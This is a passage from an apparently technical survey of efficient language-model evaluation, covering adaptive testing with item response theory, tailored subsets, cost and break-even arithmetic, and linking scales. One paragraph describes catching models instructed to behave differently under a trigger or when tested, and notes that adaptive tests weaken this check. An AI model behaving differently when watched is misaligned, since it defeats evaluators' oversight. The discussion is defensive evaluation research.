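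The gain is therefore mainly in the number of items. At the loosest threshold, ATLAS used about 31 items on average and had an accuracy error of 3.4 points. Li and colleagues didn't test 31 random items, but a random sample's error normally grows with the inverse square root of its size, so the error would be about 5.4 points, or somewhat less with IRT scoring. By the same rule, 70 random items from GSM8K would have an error of about 3.1 points, still lower than ATLAS's 3.9.

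Li and colleagues summarise the trade-off between error and test length by multiplying each method's error by its number of items, then dividing by the same product for 100 random items. This measure favours short tests. Cutting a random sample from 100 items to 25 roughly doubles its error but halves the product, so the less accurate test appears twice as efficient.

The ability errors are also harder to interpret than the accuracy errors. Li and colleagues estimated each test model's "true" ability by applying the same IRT model that ATLAS uses to its answers on the whole bank. If the IRT model's estimate of an item's difficulty is wrong, the error affects both the short test's result and the value used to check it. The comparison therefore measures how well a short test reproduces a long one under the same assumptions, but doesn't test those assumptions.

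Two additional ATLAS experiments show how much the measured error depends on the statistical method. Calculating full-bank ability with a different estimator reduced ATLAS's error on HellaSwag from 0.157 to 0.087 for the same models and benchmark. Replacing the three-parameter IRT model with the two-parameter one lowered the ability error on ARC slightly, from 0.084 to 0.076, but raised the accuracy error from 3.2 points to 6.8. On Winogrande, the two-parameter model gave the better accuracy estimates. Since a low ability error doesn't guarantee a good accuracy estimate, an evaluator who wants benchmark accuracy should choose the IRT model by checking accuracy on held-out source models.

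The conversion matters so much because scores from an adaptive selection are reliable only with a suitable correction, as Ling, Lin and colleagues note. ATLAS makes this correction by using the IRT model to predict the result on every untested item, and these predictions make up more than 85% of the estimated score on each of the five benchmarks. Lengthening the average test from 31 to 64 items lowered the accuracy error by only 0.2 points, so much of the remaining error probably comes from the predictions rather than from having too few answers.

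The reported standard errors should also be checked against the measured errors. If errors are normally distributed, a standard error of 0.1 implies an average absolute error of about 0.08. ATLAS was close to that or better on ARC and TruthfulQA, but its average error on Winogrande and GSM8K was about 0.14 or 0.15 under both methods of calculating full-bank ability. Part of the difference may come from tests that reached the 500-item limit before they were precise enough.

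Adaptive selection also needs a large pool of items. Li and colleagues ran ATLAS separately on individual MMLU subjects, where filtering sometimes left fewer than 100 items. In college chemistry, reaching a standard error of 0.1 took all 77 available items. Accepting a standard error of 0.3 cut the average to 18 items but raised the error in the ability estimate from 0.03 to 0.12.

### Rankings and close calls

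An evaluator can also calibrate the items on people. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a private Chinese item bank for medical students. More than 40,000 fourth- or fifth-year students had already answered the questions, so the researchers didn't need a response matrix from earlier AI models. Because the questions are private, they are also less likely to be in the models' training data.

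Researchers gave 38 language models the full item bank and then a separate adaptive test that stopped at a standard error of about 0.3. The adaptive test used 37 items on average, or 1.3% of the bank, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank.

The length of the test varied with the model's ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose ability was close to the students' average, needed 23 items, while OpenAI's o1 needed 73. Item difficulties ranged only from −1.11 to 1.44, and o1's ability, estimated from the full item bank, was 2.25. Even the hardest items were too easy for o1, so each answer was less informative.

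Zheng and colleagues also separated the effect of selection from that of IRT scoring. In a simulation with 3,600 test takers, adaptive selection needed 58 items on average to reach a standard error of 0.316, compared with 89 for random selection. With the real models, the root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large errors extra weight, was 0.150 units of ability for the adaptive test and 0.174 for random tests of the same length. The second figure understates the error of a single random test, because the researchers averaged 100 random tests for each model, which removed most of the chance error. The remaining error came mainly from underestimating the strongest models.

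As in the ATLAS experiments, these errors are differences between two estimates from the same IRT model. Zheng and colleagues also ran an outside check, using 141 open-ended medical questions from another benchmark. For the 34 models still available, ability estimates from the adaptive test correlated at 0.83 with scores from two automated judges. The short test therefore seems to measure more than skill at multiple-choice questions, although neither test shows whether a model is safe to use with patients.

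They report that the adaptive test put all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank, which is hard to explain. They attribute the match to clear gaps between the models, but many of the gaps are tiny. Six models had full-bank abilities between 0.93 and 0.99, a range much smaller than the typical error of 0.15. With independent errors of that size, the order of those six should have been close to random, and there are 720 possible orders. Another evaluator shouldn't expect a perfect ranking from 37 items.

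A safer approach is to report which comparisons the test can't settle. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) presents an adaptive test that does this. The paper also extends CAT to tasks such as summarising and translation, where an automatic metric or another model scores each answer on a continuous scale.

They rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and keep the usual IRT curve, but the curve now gives the expected score μ instead of the chance of a right answer:

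μ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*)))

variance of the score = *k* × μ × (1 − μ)

The value *k* describes how noisy the scores are, and the researchers estimate one value for each combination of dataset and metric. As with right-or-wrong items, the best item is one whose difficulty equals the model's ability, where μ is 0.5. To compare models *i* and *j*, the evaluator calculates:

chance that *i* is better = Φ((θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ*) / √(SE*ᵢ*² + SE*ⱼ*²))

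Here SE is the standard error of each ability estimate, and Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal curve. Suppose two models have estimated abilities of 0.5 and 0.2. If both standard errors are 0.2, the chance that the first model is better is 86%, and testing continues. If both fall to 0.1, the chance is 98%. That is enough to settle the order at the researchers' 95% confidence level, which requires 97.5% because the test is two-sided.

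The computer gives more items only to models whose order is still uncertain. When two models are close, it chooses the cheaper one to test, since more results from either would help rank them. If the budget runs out before the order is clear, it reports a tie.

Balkır and colleagues ran adaptive tests on 21 models with nine combinations of dataset and metric. They held out four models at a time and calibrated the items on the other 17. With about 22 items per model, the adaptive test had an average Kendall's tau of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the same number of random items. This means the adaptive test put about 88% of model pairs in the right order, compared with 81% for random items.

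When the adaptive test ranked one model above another, the ranking was correct 99% of the time. That figure covers only the easier half of the comparisons, because the test left 51% of pairs tied. Running every item left only 26% tied. On a benchmark for finding personal information in text, the adaptive test left 61% of pairs tied, although only 7% were actually too close to separate.

The confidence level also applies to only one pair of models at a time. Balkır and colleagues calculate that if five equally good models are ranked and each is compared with the next, the four comparisons have about an 18% chance of producing at least one false difference. An evaluator ranking many models would need a stricter threshold and more test items.

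### Adaptive tests against good fixed subsets

Random sampling is a weak baseline for a method that can use earlier results. An evaluator also needs to know how much adaptive selection improves on a good fixed subset, which can be chosen using the same results.

Balkır and colleagues made that comparison at equal cost. For each group of held-out models, they built a fixed subset from the items whose scores correlated best with the calibration models' overall results. The fixed subset's average tau was 0.71, which was 0.04 below the adaptive test's. The two methods each did best on four of the nine combinations, and random sampling did best on the ninth. Each ranking had only four models, so a single swapped pair changes tau by 0.33, and a difference of 0.04 is weak evidence that the adaptive test ranks models better. The fixed subset also does not show when two models are too close to separate.

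In the Fluid Benchmarking experiments, with about 143 items per benchmark, the adaptive test had nearly the same rank distance as metabench, a fixed subset (8.6 compared with 8.7), but less than a third of its total variation (5.5 compared with 17.9). A developer could reasonably use the fixed subset to rank finished models, but has a much better reason to test adaptively when looking for small changes between checkpoints.

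In an experiment with 12 models, *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that fixed subsets of items chosen by Fisher information had no reliable advantage over random subsets, at any size, in recovering the full-benchmark ranking. On average, a random sample has the same mix of items as the full benchmark, so it is hard to beat at reproducing its ranking.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, using answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks measure whether models refuse harmful requests. The other three measure truthfulness, how models handle risky health questions, and whether they wrongly refuse harmless requests. The researchers removed items on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067.

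With so many items and relatively few models, some items look highly discriminating only by chance, and selecting the items with the highest values will pick many of these. To test this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves and chose the 25 most discriminating items using one half. On AdvBench, one of the refusal benchmarks, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. Adding a statistical penalty on extreme values raised this to 68%. They used the penalised estimates for both their fixed and adaptive tests.

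They then calibrated the items on three quarters of the models and tested the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptive items estimated the full score with an RMSE 18% to 34% lower than ten random items did. They base their statement that an evaluator can recover some safety scores from 1% to 3% of the items on this result. The advantage fell to 4% to 21% with 25 items, and with 50 items random sampling was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

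They also built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each of the broad traits that they found in the results:

| Trait | RMSE, fixed test | RMSE, random items | Rank correlation, fixed test | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness in refusing | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

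In a blog post about the study, the researchers describe these errors as about 5% of a standard deviation. That can't be right, because errors that small would give almost perfect rank correlations. The figures make more sense as errors of four to seven points on a score from 0 to 100.

For a combined score over all eight benchmarks, adaptive selection was better than the fixed test between 50 and 100 items, but the stated results don't establish which was better below 50, where short tests matter most. Adaptive selection had a lower error than random sampling at every size, though the two were practically equal beyond 100 items. With 25 items, its error was 22% lower, and random sampling needed about 55 items to match it. The fixed test beat random sampling only from 10 to 50 items and then fell behind. For these shorter tests, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues state how far ahead of random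 sampling each method was, but not how far apart the two methods were.

The benefit also depends on the benchmark. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, ran adaptive tests on six safety benchmarks. Adaptive selection needed about a hundredth as many items when some items were much more discriminating than others, but the saving was smaller when discrimination was more uniform. They recommend fixed subsets as a complement to adaptive tests for public leaderboards, where it helps if everyone uses the same items.

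Adaptive tests also make it harder to check for models that deliberately behave differently when someone is testing them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for such models by searching for answers that don't fit a model's estimated ability, such as failures on easy items combined with success on hard ones. When they instructed models to act with extreme caution only in one category or after a trigger phrase, this check caught at least 80% of cases, using 196 items of varied difficulty. An adaptive test mostly gives a model items that it has about an even chance of passing, so neither a pass nor a failure is surprising, and the check has fewer unexpected answers to detect. Adding a few very easy and very hard items would make the test slightly longer but keep the check partly effective.

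For a combined safety score, the definition of the score can matter more than the selection of items. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so differences between models partly cancel out in a plain average of the benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the score for wrongly refusing harmless requests, so that these refusals raised the combined score. With 25 random items, the rank correlation with the full combined score rose from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any of their selection methods achieved over random sampling. The reversed score is easier to estimate, but it rewards a model for refusing harmless requests, so an evaluator should first decide whether it measures anything useful.

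## What a per-model test costs in full

A 30-item test drawn from a 6,000-item benchmark looks 99.5% cheaper than the full benchmark, but that figure counts only the items the target model answers. In their survey, Ling and colleagues give a fuller sum for a series of target models:

total cost = building + refreshing + Σ (cost of each target's test)

Building the benchmark covers the response matrix and the calculations on it, and refreshing it covers later updates. Testing each target model includes running the probe and the chosen items, calculating the score, and doing any extra runs to check a doubtful result. Ling and colleagues count waiting time separately, because running items in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the number of runs.

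The table lists the costs in the order an evaluator pays them, for 100 source models, 6,000 items and 30 items per target.

| Cost | When the evaluator pays it | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Response matrix | Once, before the first test | 600,000 item runs |
| Item calibration or clustering | For each version of the matrix | Computing time only |
| Probe | For every target | 10 item runs |
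| Chosen items | For every target | 20 item runs |
| Waiting between rounds | For every target | One pause with TailoredBench, 29 with item-by-item selection |
| Refreshing the matrix | As models improve | 6,000 item runs for each new source model |
| Logs | For every target | Storage and staff time |

TailoredBench's ten probe items count towards the 30, and an item-by-item test has no separate probe.

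Calibration can take a lot of computing. Li and colleagues considered it impractical to fit ATLAS's IRT model to a whole item pool, so they split HellaSwag's 5,600 items into 50 groups, calibrated each group separately and then put the results on one scale. They estimate that the computation grows with the cube of the number of items, so using 50 equal groups would cut it by a factor of about 2,500.

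### The break-even point

Suppose the evaluator has to build the response matrix. With *S* source models and *N* items, that takes *S* × *N* item runs. Each target then answers *n* items instead of *N*, which saves *N* − *n* runs. The method has paid for itself when the savings equal the initial cost:

break-even number of targets = *S* × *N* / (*N* − *n*)

In the example, the matrix takes 600,000 item runs and each short test saves 5,970. The break-even point is 600,000 / 5,970 ≈ 100.5 targets, so the method reduces total runs starting with the 101st target. When *n* is small compared with *N*, the break-even number is always close to *S*, because each short test saves almost one full evaluation and the matrix takes *S* full evaluations.

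The overall saving grows slowly after that. With 200 targets, the total is 606,000 item runs instead of 1,200,000, a saving of about half. The saving reaches 90% only with more than 1,000 targets.

A method that needs thousands of source models could hardly ever save as many item runs as it takes to build its matrix of results. ATLAS calibrated HellaSwag on 3,467 models. Collecting those results from scratch would take over 19 million item runs, and the method would break even only after testing almost 3,500 target models.

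The formula assumes that every item run costs the same. If the source models cost a tenth as much to run as the targets, the matrix in the example costs as much as 60,000 item runs on a target, and the method saves money from the 11th target onward. Small open models are cheap to run, but their errors may not resemble those of a large target.

The formula also measures savings against running the full benchmark, but the evaluator could take a larger random sample instead. On HellaSwag, Yuan and colleagues had an error of 1.8 points with 30 tailored items and 3.0 points with 150 random ones. By the square-root rule for random error, a random sample would need about 420 items to match TailoredBench. Tailoring therefore saves about 390 items per target rather than 5,970, and these savings would offset the items run to build a matrix of 100 source models only after about 1,550 targets. The same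 calculation for GSM8K, with 40 tailored items, gives about 2,500 targets.

### When the matrix is free

When a public leaderboard already provides the results the method needs, no initial runs are necessary, and the method saves item runs starting with the first target model. Yuan and colleagues took most of their data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and Li and colleagues took all of theirs from it.

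*OpenEval*, a newer collection, holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), which introduced it, every benchmark run already produces a record of each answer, but evaluators routinely discard these records after calculating overall scores. The number of models per dataset in OpenEval ranges from 11 to 252, and a dataset with only 11 would give TailoredBench very few source models to choose from.

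Free records are useful only if the evaluator tests the target model the same way the source models were tested. Ling and colleagues advise keeping the prompts, judges, decoding settings and agent software the same in full and shortened evaluations. If the source models answered under a different prompt, a mismatch with the target might come from the prompt rather than the model. OpenEval stores the settings and exact input for each response, which makes it easier to check whether the test conditions match.

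A new or private benchmark has no such records. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this cost and argue that later savings justify it, but that is true only if enough target models are tested. Ling and colleagues rate the family of methods that includes TailoredBench as having a low building cost. That rating fits the many methods in the family that need no results from earlier models, but not TailoredBench, which needs a complete response matrix.

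Even a matrix with few models can be large. To test its selection methods, *Coresets Before Score Sets* ran 18 leading models on 61,498 items from 35 benchmarks, a matrix of 1,106,964 entries. About 4% of the entries were missing, partly because some models were no longer available, and had to be filled with predictions.

### Waiting between rounds

A test with few items can still take a long time. If the evaluator can run a whole round at once, the waiting time is roughly:

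waiting time = number of rounds × (time for the slowest item + time to choose the next items)

Suppose each item takes one minute, choosing items takes no time, and the evaluator can run up to 100 items at once.

| Test | Items | Rounds of selection | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 6,000 | 1 | 60 |
| Fixed subset | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-stage tailoring | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Item-by-item selection in batches of five | 30 | 6 | 6 |
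| Item-by-item selection | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The item-by-item test uses 0.5% of the items but takes half as long as the full benchmark. If the evaluator could run 200 items at once, both would take 30 minutes. Two-stage tailoring adds only one pause, although in TailoredBench's published procedure that pause lasts until the slowest target in the run finishes the probe.

The difference matters most for agents, systems that use a language model and software tools to carry out a task in many steps. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) spread agent evaluations across hundreds of virtual machines and cut the time from weeks to hours. An adaptive test loses most of that benefit because it runs tasks one at a time. If each task took half an hour, an adaptive test of 40 tasks would take 20 hours, while 250 machines could finish 500 tasks in one hour.

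When items are slow and the evaluator has spare capacity, choosing items in batches saves time. In the agent example, eight batches of five tasks would take four hours. Batching loses some precision because the computer chooses all five tasks using the same ability estimate. The loss is greatest at the start, when the estimate may be far from the truth. In the earlier CAT example, the evaluator would learn less about a model two units above average from five items of average difficulty than from one well-matched item. Spreading the first batch over a range of difficulties reduces this risk. A batch can also continue past the point where the stopping rule would have ended the test, so smaller batches may be better when each item is expensive.

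Batches help less when the evaluator has many models to test. The evaluator can keep the machines busy by running a separate item-by-item test for each model at the same time. Each model's result still takes as long to arrive, but the whole group finishes sooner than if the models were tested one after another.

Choosing the items takes time too. Li and colleagues report 9.4 to 75.5 seconds per model for ATLAS, depending on the benchmark and the required precision. They call these "end-to-end runtimes", but the answers came from leaderboard records, so the times cover only choosing the items and checking whether to stop, not running the model.

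Selection took longest for HellaSwag, which has the largest item bank, at about 1.8 seconds per item in an average test of 41 items. If a model took ten seconds to answer each item, the whole test would take about eight minutes, and selection would account for a sixth of that. For a model that answers in a fraction of a second, selection would take most of the time. A modern computer should be able to apply a short formula to 5,600 items much faster than this, so better software could probably reduce the delay.

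### Refreshing the matrix and keeping logs

Source models become less useful as models improve, so an evaluator has to add newer ones from time to time and run each on the full benchmark. Replacing a quarter of the 100 source models every year would take 150,000 item runs, and the evaluator would have to test 26 targets a year to save that many.

The short tests provide little data for this. A target model that has answered 30 of 6,000 items leaves 99.5% of its row in the matrix empty. IRT calibration can use incomplete rows, but TailoredBench cannot.

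Full runs to check doubtful results can supply complete rows, but they soon account for most of the item runs on targets. If the evaluator has to run one target in 20 on the remaining 5,970 items, the average number of item runs per target rises from 30 to about 330. The break-even point in the example rises only from 101 targets to 106, but an evaluator who gets the matrix for free would need 11 times as many item runs as planned.

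Ling and colleagues also call for complete logs of adaptive tests, since each model gets a different sequence of items. For others to reproduce a result, the log should record the items in order, the answers, the estimate after each round, the random seed, and the versions of the matrix and the software. If the method draws items at random with unequal probabilities, the log must also include those probabilities, because the score depends on them.

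Test records cost little to store. Kapoor and Stroebl published logs containing 2.5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from 21,730 attempts at tasks, or about 115,000 tokens per attempt. As plain text, they would take up roughly ten gigabytes. Organising such records is harder, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* describes the work of curating, standardising and updating them across many benchmarks as too much for any single research group.

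### What an evaluation costs in money

Yuan and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that running HELM on a model with about 10 billion parameters takes over $1,700 in fees to model providers, or more than 1,200 GPU hours. HELM mostly requires short answers, whereas an agent may call a model dozens of times during one task.

Kapoor and Stroebl spent about $40,000 on their 21,730 attempts, an average of $1.84 each, across nine models and nine benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses prices from the same leaderboard and puts the median cost of testing one agent on its selected benchmarks at about $800. The 242 runs in its data, each testing one agent on one benchmark, cost about $46,000, or $190 per run on average.

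Individual runs can cost far more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one run of a leading model on GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, at $2,829 before savings from reusing text that the model has already processed. It also reports that costs varied by a factor of 33 between agent configurations on identical tasks. At that ratio, 30 tasks in the most expensive configuration would cost as much as 990 in the cheapest. The number of tasks is therefore a poor guide to the total cost when an evaluator compares different agents.

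Tasks also differ in price. An adaptive test gives a strong agent hard tasks, which probably take more steps and cost more than average. An evaluator could allow for this by choosing the task with the most information per dollar. In the simplest IRT model, a task that the agent has a 50% chance of solving provides 0.25 units of information, and one with an 80% chance provides 0.16. If the harder task costs $4 and the easier one $1, the easier task provides more than twice as much information per dollar.

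*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of running an agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, at $350 to $500, or $0.70 to $1 per task. Running 100 agents on the full set would therefore cost $35,000 to $50,000, and a 40-task test would save $322 to $460 for each new agent. The savings would cover the initial cost after 109 new agents, but many agents' results on this benchmark are already public.

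Ge and colleagues used such results to test 30 agents adaptively. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The researchers estimated an ability for each language model and each scaffold from other agents' results, then added the two to predict the ability of a new combination. The adaptive test started from this prediction.

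The prediction made before the agent had tried any tasks had an average error of 0.79 units of ability. Without that prediction, a test with randomly chosen tasks needed about ten tasks to do as well. At the average price per task, the prediction therefore saves $7 to $10 per agent. By about 40 tasks, all the methods had similar errors, so an evaluator who can afford $28 to $40 per agent could choose the tasks at random with little loss of accuracy. The evaluator would still need the tasks' estimated difficulties to calculate the agent's ability.

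Agent benchmarks often have few tasks, which pushes the break-even point further above the number of source models. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents in a command-line terminal, has 89 tasks, and its public leaderboard listed 101 agents when *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* collected its data. If an evaluator had to pay to run all 101 agents on all 89 tasks and then gave each new agent 30 tasks, the method would break even only after 153 new agents.

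### Choosing items without earlier models' results

A random sample avoids the response matrix altogether. The method in *Coresets Before Score Sets* tries to improve on random sampling by choosing items from their text. A language model converts the text of each item, together with its correct answer or other scoring information, into a list of numbers. Items with similar text get similar lists. The method then looks for a set of items with the highest coverage:

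coverage = Σ (similarity between item *i* and the most similar chosen item), over all items *i*

The method builds the test set one item at a time, always adding the item that increases coverage most. This ensures at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Good coverage of the text doesn't guarantee an accurate score, so the researchers compared the estimates with full results from their 18 models on 35 benchmarks.

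The table shows the average relative error, which is the error as a percentage of the model's true score. For a model with a true score of 50%, a relative error of 5% is 2.5 percentage points. The skill scores cover tool use by agents, coding, following instructions, knowledge and mathematics.

| Items | Overall score: random | Overall score: chosen by text | Skill scores: random | Skill scores: chosen by text |
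|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8.4% | 5.0% | 21.3% | 14.1% |
| 120 | 9.1% | 5.9% | 17.9% | 13.9% |
| 160 | 8.3% | 5.5% | 17.5% | 12.7% |
| 200 | 7.9% | 5.3% | 17.4% | 11.3% |

Choosing items by text reduced the error at every test size. The overall score was much more accurate than the skill scores because errors in different skills partly cancel out. Even in a 200-item test, each benchmark contributed fewer than six items on average, which is too few to report separate benchmark scores.

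The researchers also tried the same selection procedure with item descriptions learned from the models' results. With 80 items, the overall score had a relative error of 14.1%, worse than with random selection. They attribute this to having only 18 models, since the descriptions changed a lot with the choice of models. A small response matrix can therefore be expensive and still lead to a worse selection than the text alone.

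The text-based method still used some model results. The researchers used 12 models at a time to tune one setting, which controls how many similar items the calculation considers, and tested the selection on the other six. A team with a new benchmark would have to guess this setting or run a few models first.

The method also gives every target the same items. To match items to a target's ability, an evaluator needs to know how difficult the items are. Zheng and colleagues estimated difficulty from students' answers, but few benchmarks have such records. Ge and colleagues instead predicted the difficulty of coding tasks from the problem description, the existing code, the tests and the correct solution. They had a language model rate each task on features such as how much specialist knowledge it requires, then fitted a formula that converts the ratings into a difficulty.

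Predicted difficulties, combined with estimates of the agents' abilities, can be scored on how well they separate successes from failures, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the predicted difficulties scored 0.84, compared with 0.72 using only each agent's average success rate and 0.95 using difficulties estimated from complete results.

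Predictions for a new benchmark were less accurate. When Ge and colleagues fitted the formula on three other benchmarks, its predictions scored 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, and 0.74 on GSO, which tests whether agents can make programs faster. Difficulties estimated from complete results scored 0.91 on both. They describe the predictions as "a coarse first estimate" that designers can refine as results arrive. Their adaptive test used difficulties estimated from other agents' results, so it is unclear how many extra tasks an adaptive test would need if it started from predicted difficulties.

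## Comparing models that answered different questions

The share of items that a model gets right on an adaptive test is a poor guide to its strength, because the test gives stronger models harder items. In the invented pool of 610 items from the earlier CAT example, a model with an ability of −0.6 would get about 40% of the whole pool right, and a model with an ability of 1.8 would get about 78% right. On an adaptive test, both would get roughly half of their items right.

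Plain averages on TailoredBench's N-sets can mislead too. In the method's worked example, model X got three of its four items right when the evaluator tested it alongside Y, but only two of four alongside Z.

### Two ways to make results comparable

TailoredBench solves the problem by estimating every model's score on the same full benchmark. This works if, as Yuan and colleagues assume, a target model's native source models are good predictors of its results on the untested items. Each target has its own set of native source models, and some sets will match their target better than others. Two estimates can therefore be wrong by different amounts or in opposite directions, and both errors affect the difference between them.

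Computerized adaptive testing (CAT) places every model on one ability scale by adjusting for the difficulty of the items each model answered. This works if each item's difficulty and discrimination are the same for every model.

That assumption is strong. In the two-parameter IRT model, a model with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of success on every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) allows for models that do unusually well on particular items by giving each model and each item a position on a map. For a given overall performance and item easiness, the closer a model is to an item, the better its chance of success. If an adaptive test gave one model mostly nearby items and another mostly distant ones, an ordinary ability scale would make the first look too strong.

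Li and colleagues checked how well a single scale fits the five benchmarks in their ATLAS experiments. By a standard measure of misfit, the fit was good on HellaSwag and GSM8K and acceptable on the other three. After accounting for ability, between 0.2% and 2.1% of item pairs, depending on the benchmark, still had a correlation above about 0.20. These figures are reassuring, but they describe thousands of models together, and a scale that fits well overall can still be inaccurate for the two models an evaluator wants to compare.

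### Linking separate scales

If an evaluator calibrates all the items together, they are on one scale, and two adaptive tests can give comparable ability estimates without sharing a single item. If the evaluator calibrates items in separate batches or adds new ones later, they may be on different scales, because ability has no natural zero or unit. The two-parameter formula depends only on *a*(θ − *b*). Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every discrimination.

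Linking finds the stretch, *A*, and the shift, *B*, that convert one scale into another:

new ability = *A* × old ability + *B*

new difficulty = *A* × old difficulty + *B*

new discrimination = old discrimination / *A*

To find *A* and *B*, the evaluator needs items or test takers that appear on both scales. Shared items have a difficulty on each scale, and shared test takers have an ability on each. The mean–sigma method chooses *A* and *B* so that, after conversion, the shared values have the same average and standard deviation on both scales.

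Suppose the same group of models has an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the first scale, but an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the second. The constants for converting the second scale to the first are *A* = 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 and *B* = 0 − 1.25 × 0.5 = −0.625. An item with difficulty 1.3 and discrimination 1.5 on the second scale has difficulty 1.0 and discrimination 1.2 on the first.

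ATLAS links by shared test takers, as follows:

1. Li and colleagues divided each benchmark's items into separate subsets of at least 100.
2. They calibrated each subset on its own, using the same models every time.
3. They compared those models' performance across the subsets and found the stretch and shift that made the average and spread match.
4. They applied the same conversion to the item parameters, which put all the items in the benchmark on one scale.

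Every calibration model had answered every item, so thousands of models could serve as the link. Examiners can rarely do this with people.

Two subsets can have the same averages and spreads without measuring the same ability. If one tested mostly arithmetic and the other mostly vocabulary, the procedure would still match them, even if the models ranked quite differently on the two. An evaluator can check for this by correlating the models' abilities across subsets. ATLAS links items only within a benchmark, so an ability of 1 on GSM8K is not comparable with an ability of 1 on ARC.

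Few evaluators have thousands of shared models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined two links between tests that had very few models in common. For each link, Costa fitted a line relating scores on the new test to scores on the old one. A slope of 1 means that changing the test shifts every score by the same amount on the chosen scale.

The evaluation organisation METR has a measure of how long a task AI agents can complete. Seven systems had results on both versions of it, and the slope was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Six systems had results on both MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, and the slope ranged from 0.98 to 1.98 depending on how Costa transformed the scores. With so few systems, neither comparison could reliably detect a departure from a slope of 1 smaller than about 25%. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure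 would take roughly 23 to 31 shared systems if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Choosing systems from across the range of scores should reduce that number.

Shared items are more convenient when a benchmark keeps growing. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes anchor items, calibrated on a reference panel of models, that define the scale for items added later. An evaluator can estimate the difficulty of new items on that scale by giving them to models that have also answered the anchors.

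TailoredBench estimates each target model's score on the full benchmark, so it doesn't need to link the results. Every target answers the same ten G-set items, as it would anchor items, but the method doesn't use them for linking.

### The value of common items

An unusually hard selection has less effect on the gap between two models if both answer the same items. Models that answer different items lose this benefit. For plain averages, the standard error of the gap is:

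standard error = √((*v*₁ + *v*₂ − 2*r*√(*v*₁*v*₂)) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of items per model, *v* is *p*(1 − *p*) for a model with accuracy *p*, and *r* is the correlation between the two models' results on the same item. *r* is zero when each model gets a separate random set of items.

If two models have accuracies of 80% and 76%, and their results correlate at 0.5, then on 100 shared items they would typically both be right on 69 and both be wrong on 13. Only the other 18 items affect the gap between their scores, with the stronger model alone right on about 11 and the weaker model alone right on about 7.

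| Items per model | Standard error, separate items | Standard error, same items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.5 points | 13.1 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 4.1 points |
| 400 | 2.9 points | 2.1 points |

Each model would need about 200 separate items to match the precision of 100 shared ones. Even then, the standard error would be slightly larger than the four-point gap. A direct comparison on TailoredBench's ten shared items would be very imprecise, as the first row shows.

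These figures are for plain averages of random items, so they don't apply directly to TailoredBench or CAT, which use earlier models' results to adjust for differences between items. If an IRT model already accounts for each item's difficulty, getting harder items no longer makes an AI model look weaker, and giving models the same items reduces noise less.

Sharing items still helps when the estimated difficulties are wrong. Suppose the response matrix makes an item look easier than it is. If both models answer it, both ability estimates tend to be too low and much of the error cancels in the comparison, whereas if only one model answers it, that model is at a disadvantage. Ling and colleagues note that uncertainty in item parameters can affect model comparisons as well as item selection.

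Balkır and colleagues calculate the chance that one model is better than another by assuming that the errors in the two ability estimates are independent and that the item difficulties are known. When the models answer different items and the difficulty estimates contain errors, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula implies, so a 95% confidence level may be too high. When the models share many items, some of the errors cancel and the formula may overstate the uncertainty.

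When two models have similar scores, the evaluator can run each of them on the items that only the other has answered. If two 30-item tests have six items in common, this takes 24 more runs per model and gives 54 shared items. Those 54 aren't a random sample of the benchmark, so the raw score difference applies only to those items. The evaluator still needs the IRT model or suitable weights to estimate the difference on the whole benchmark.

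### When ability and accuracy disagree

Two models can have the same accuracy but different abilities. Li and colleagues give an example from Winogrande, where two models both have an accuracy of 0.833 but have abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher ability did better on the harder items, and the other did better on the easier ones.

When two models answer the same items, their ability estimates under two-parameter IRT differ only if the total discrimination of the items each gets right differs. Neither model gets extra credit because the items it got right were harder. Suppose a test has four items of difficulty 0, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. One model gets only the first two right, and another gets only the last two right. Both score 50%, but their most likely abilities are 0.86 and −0.86.

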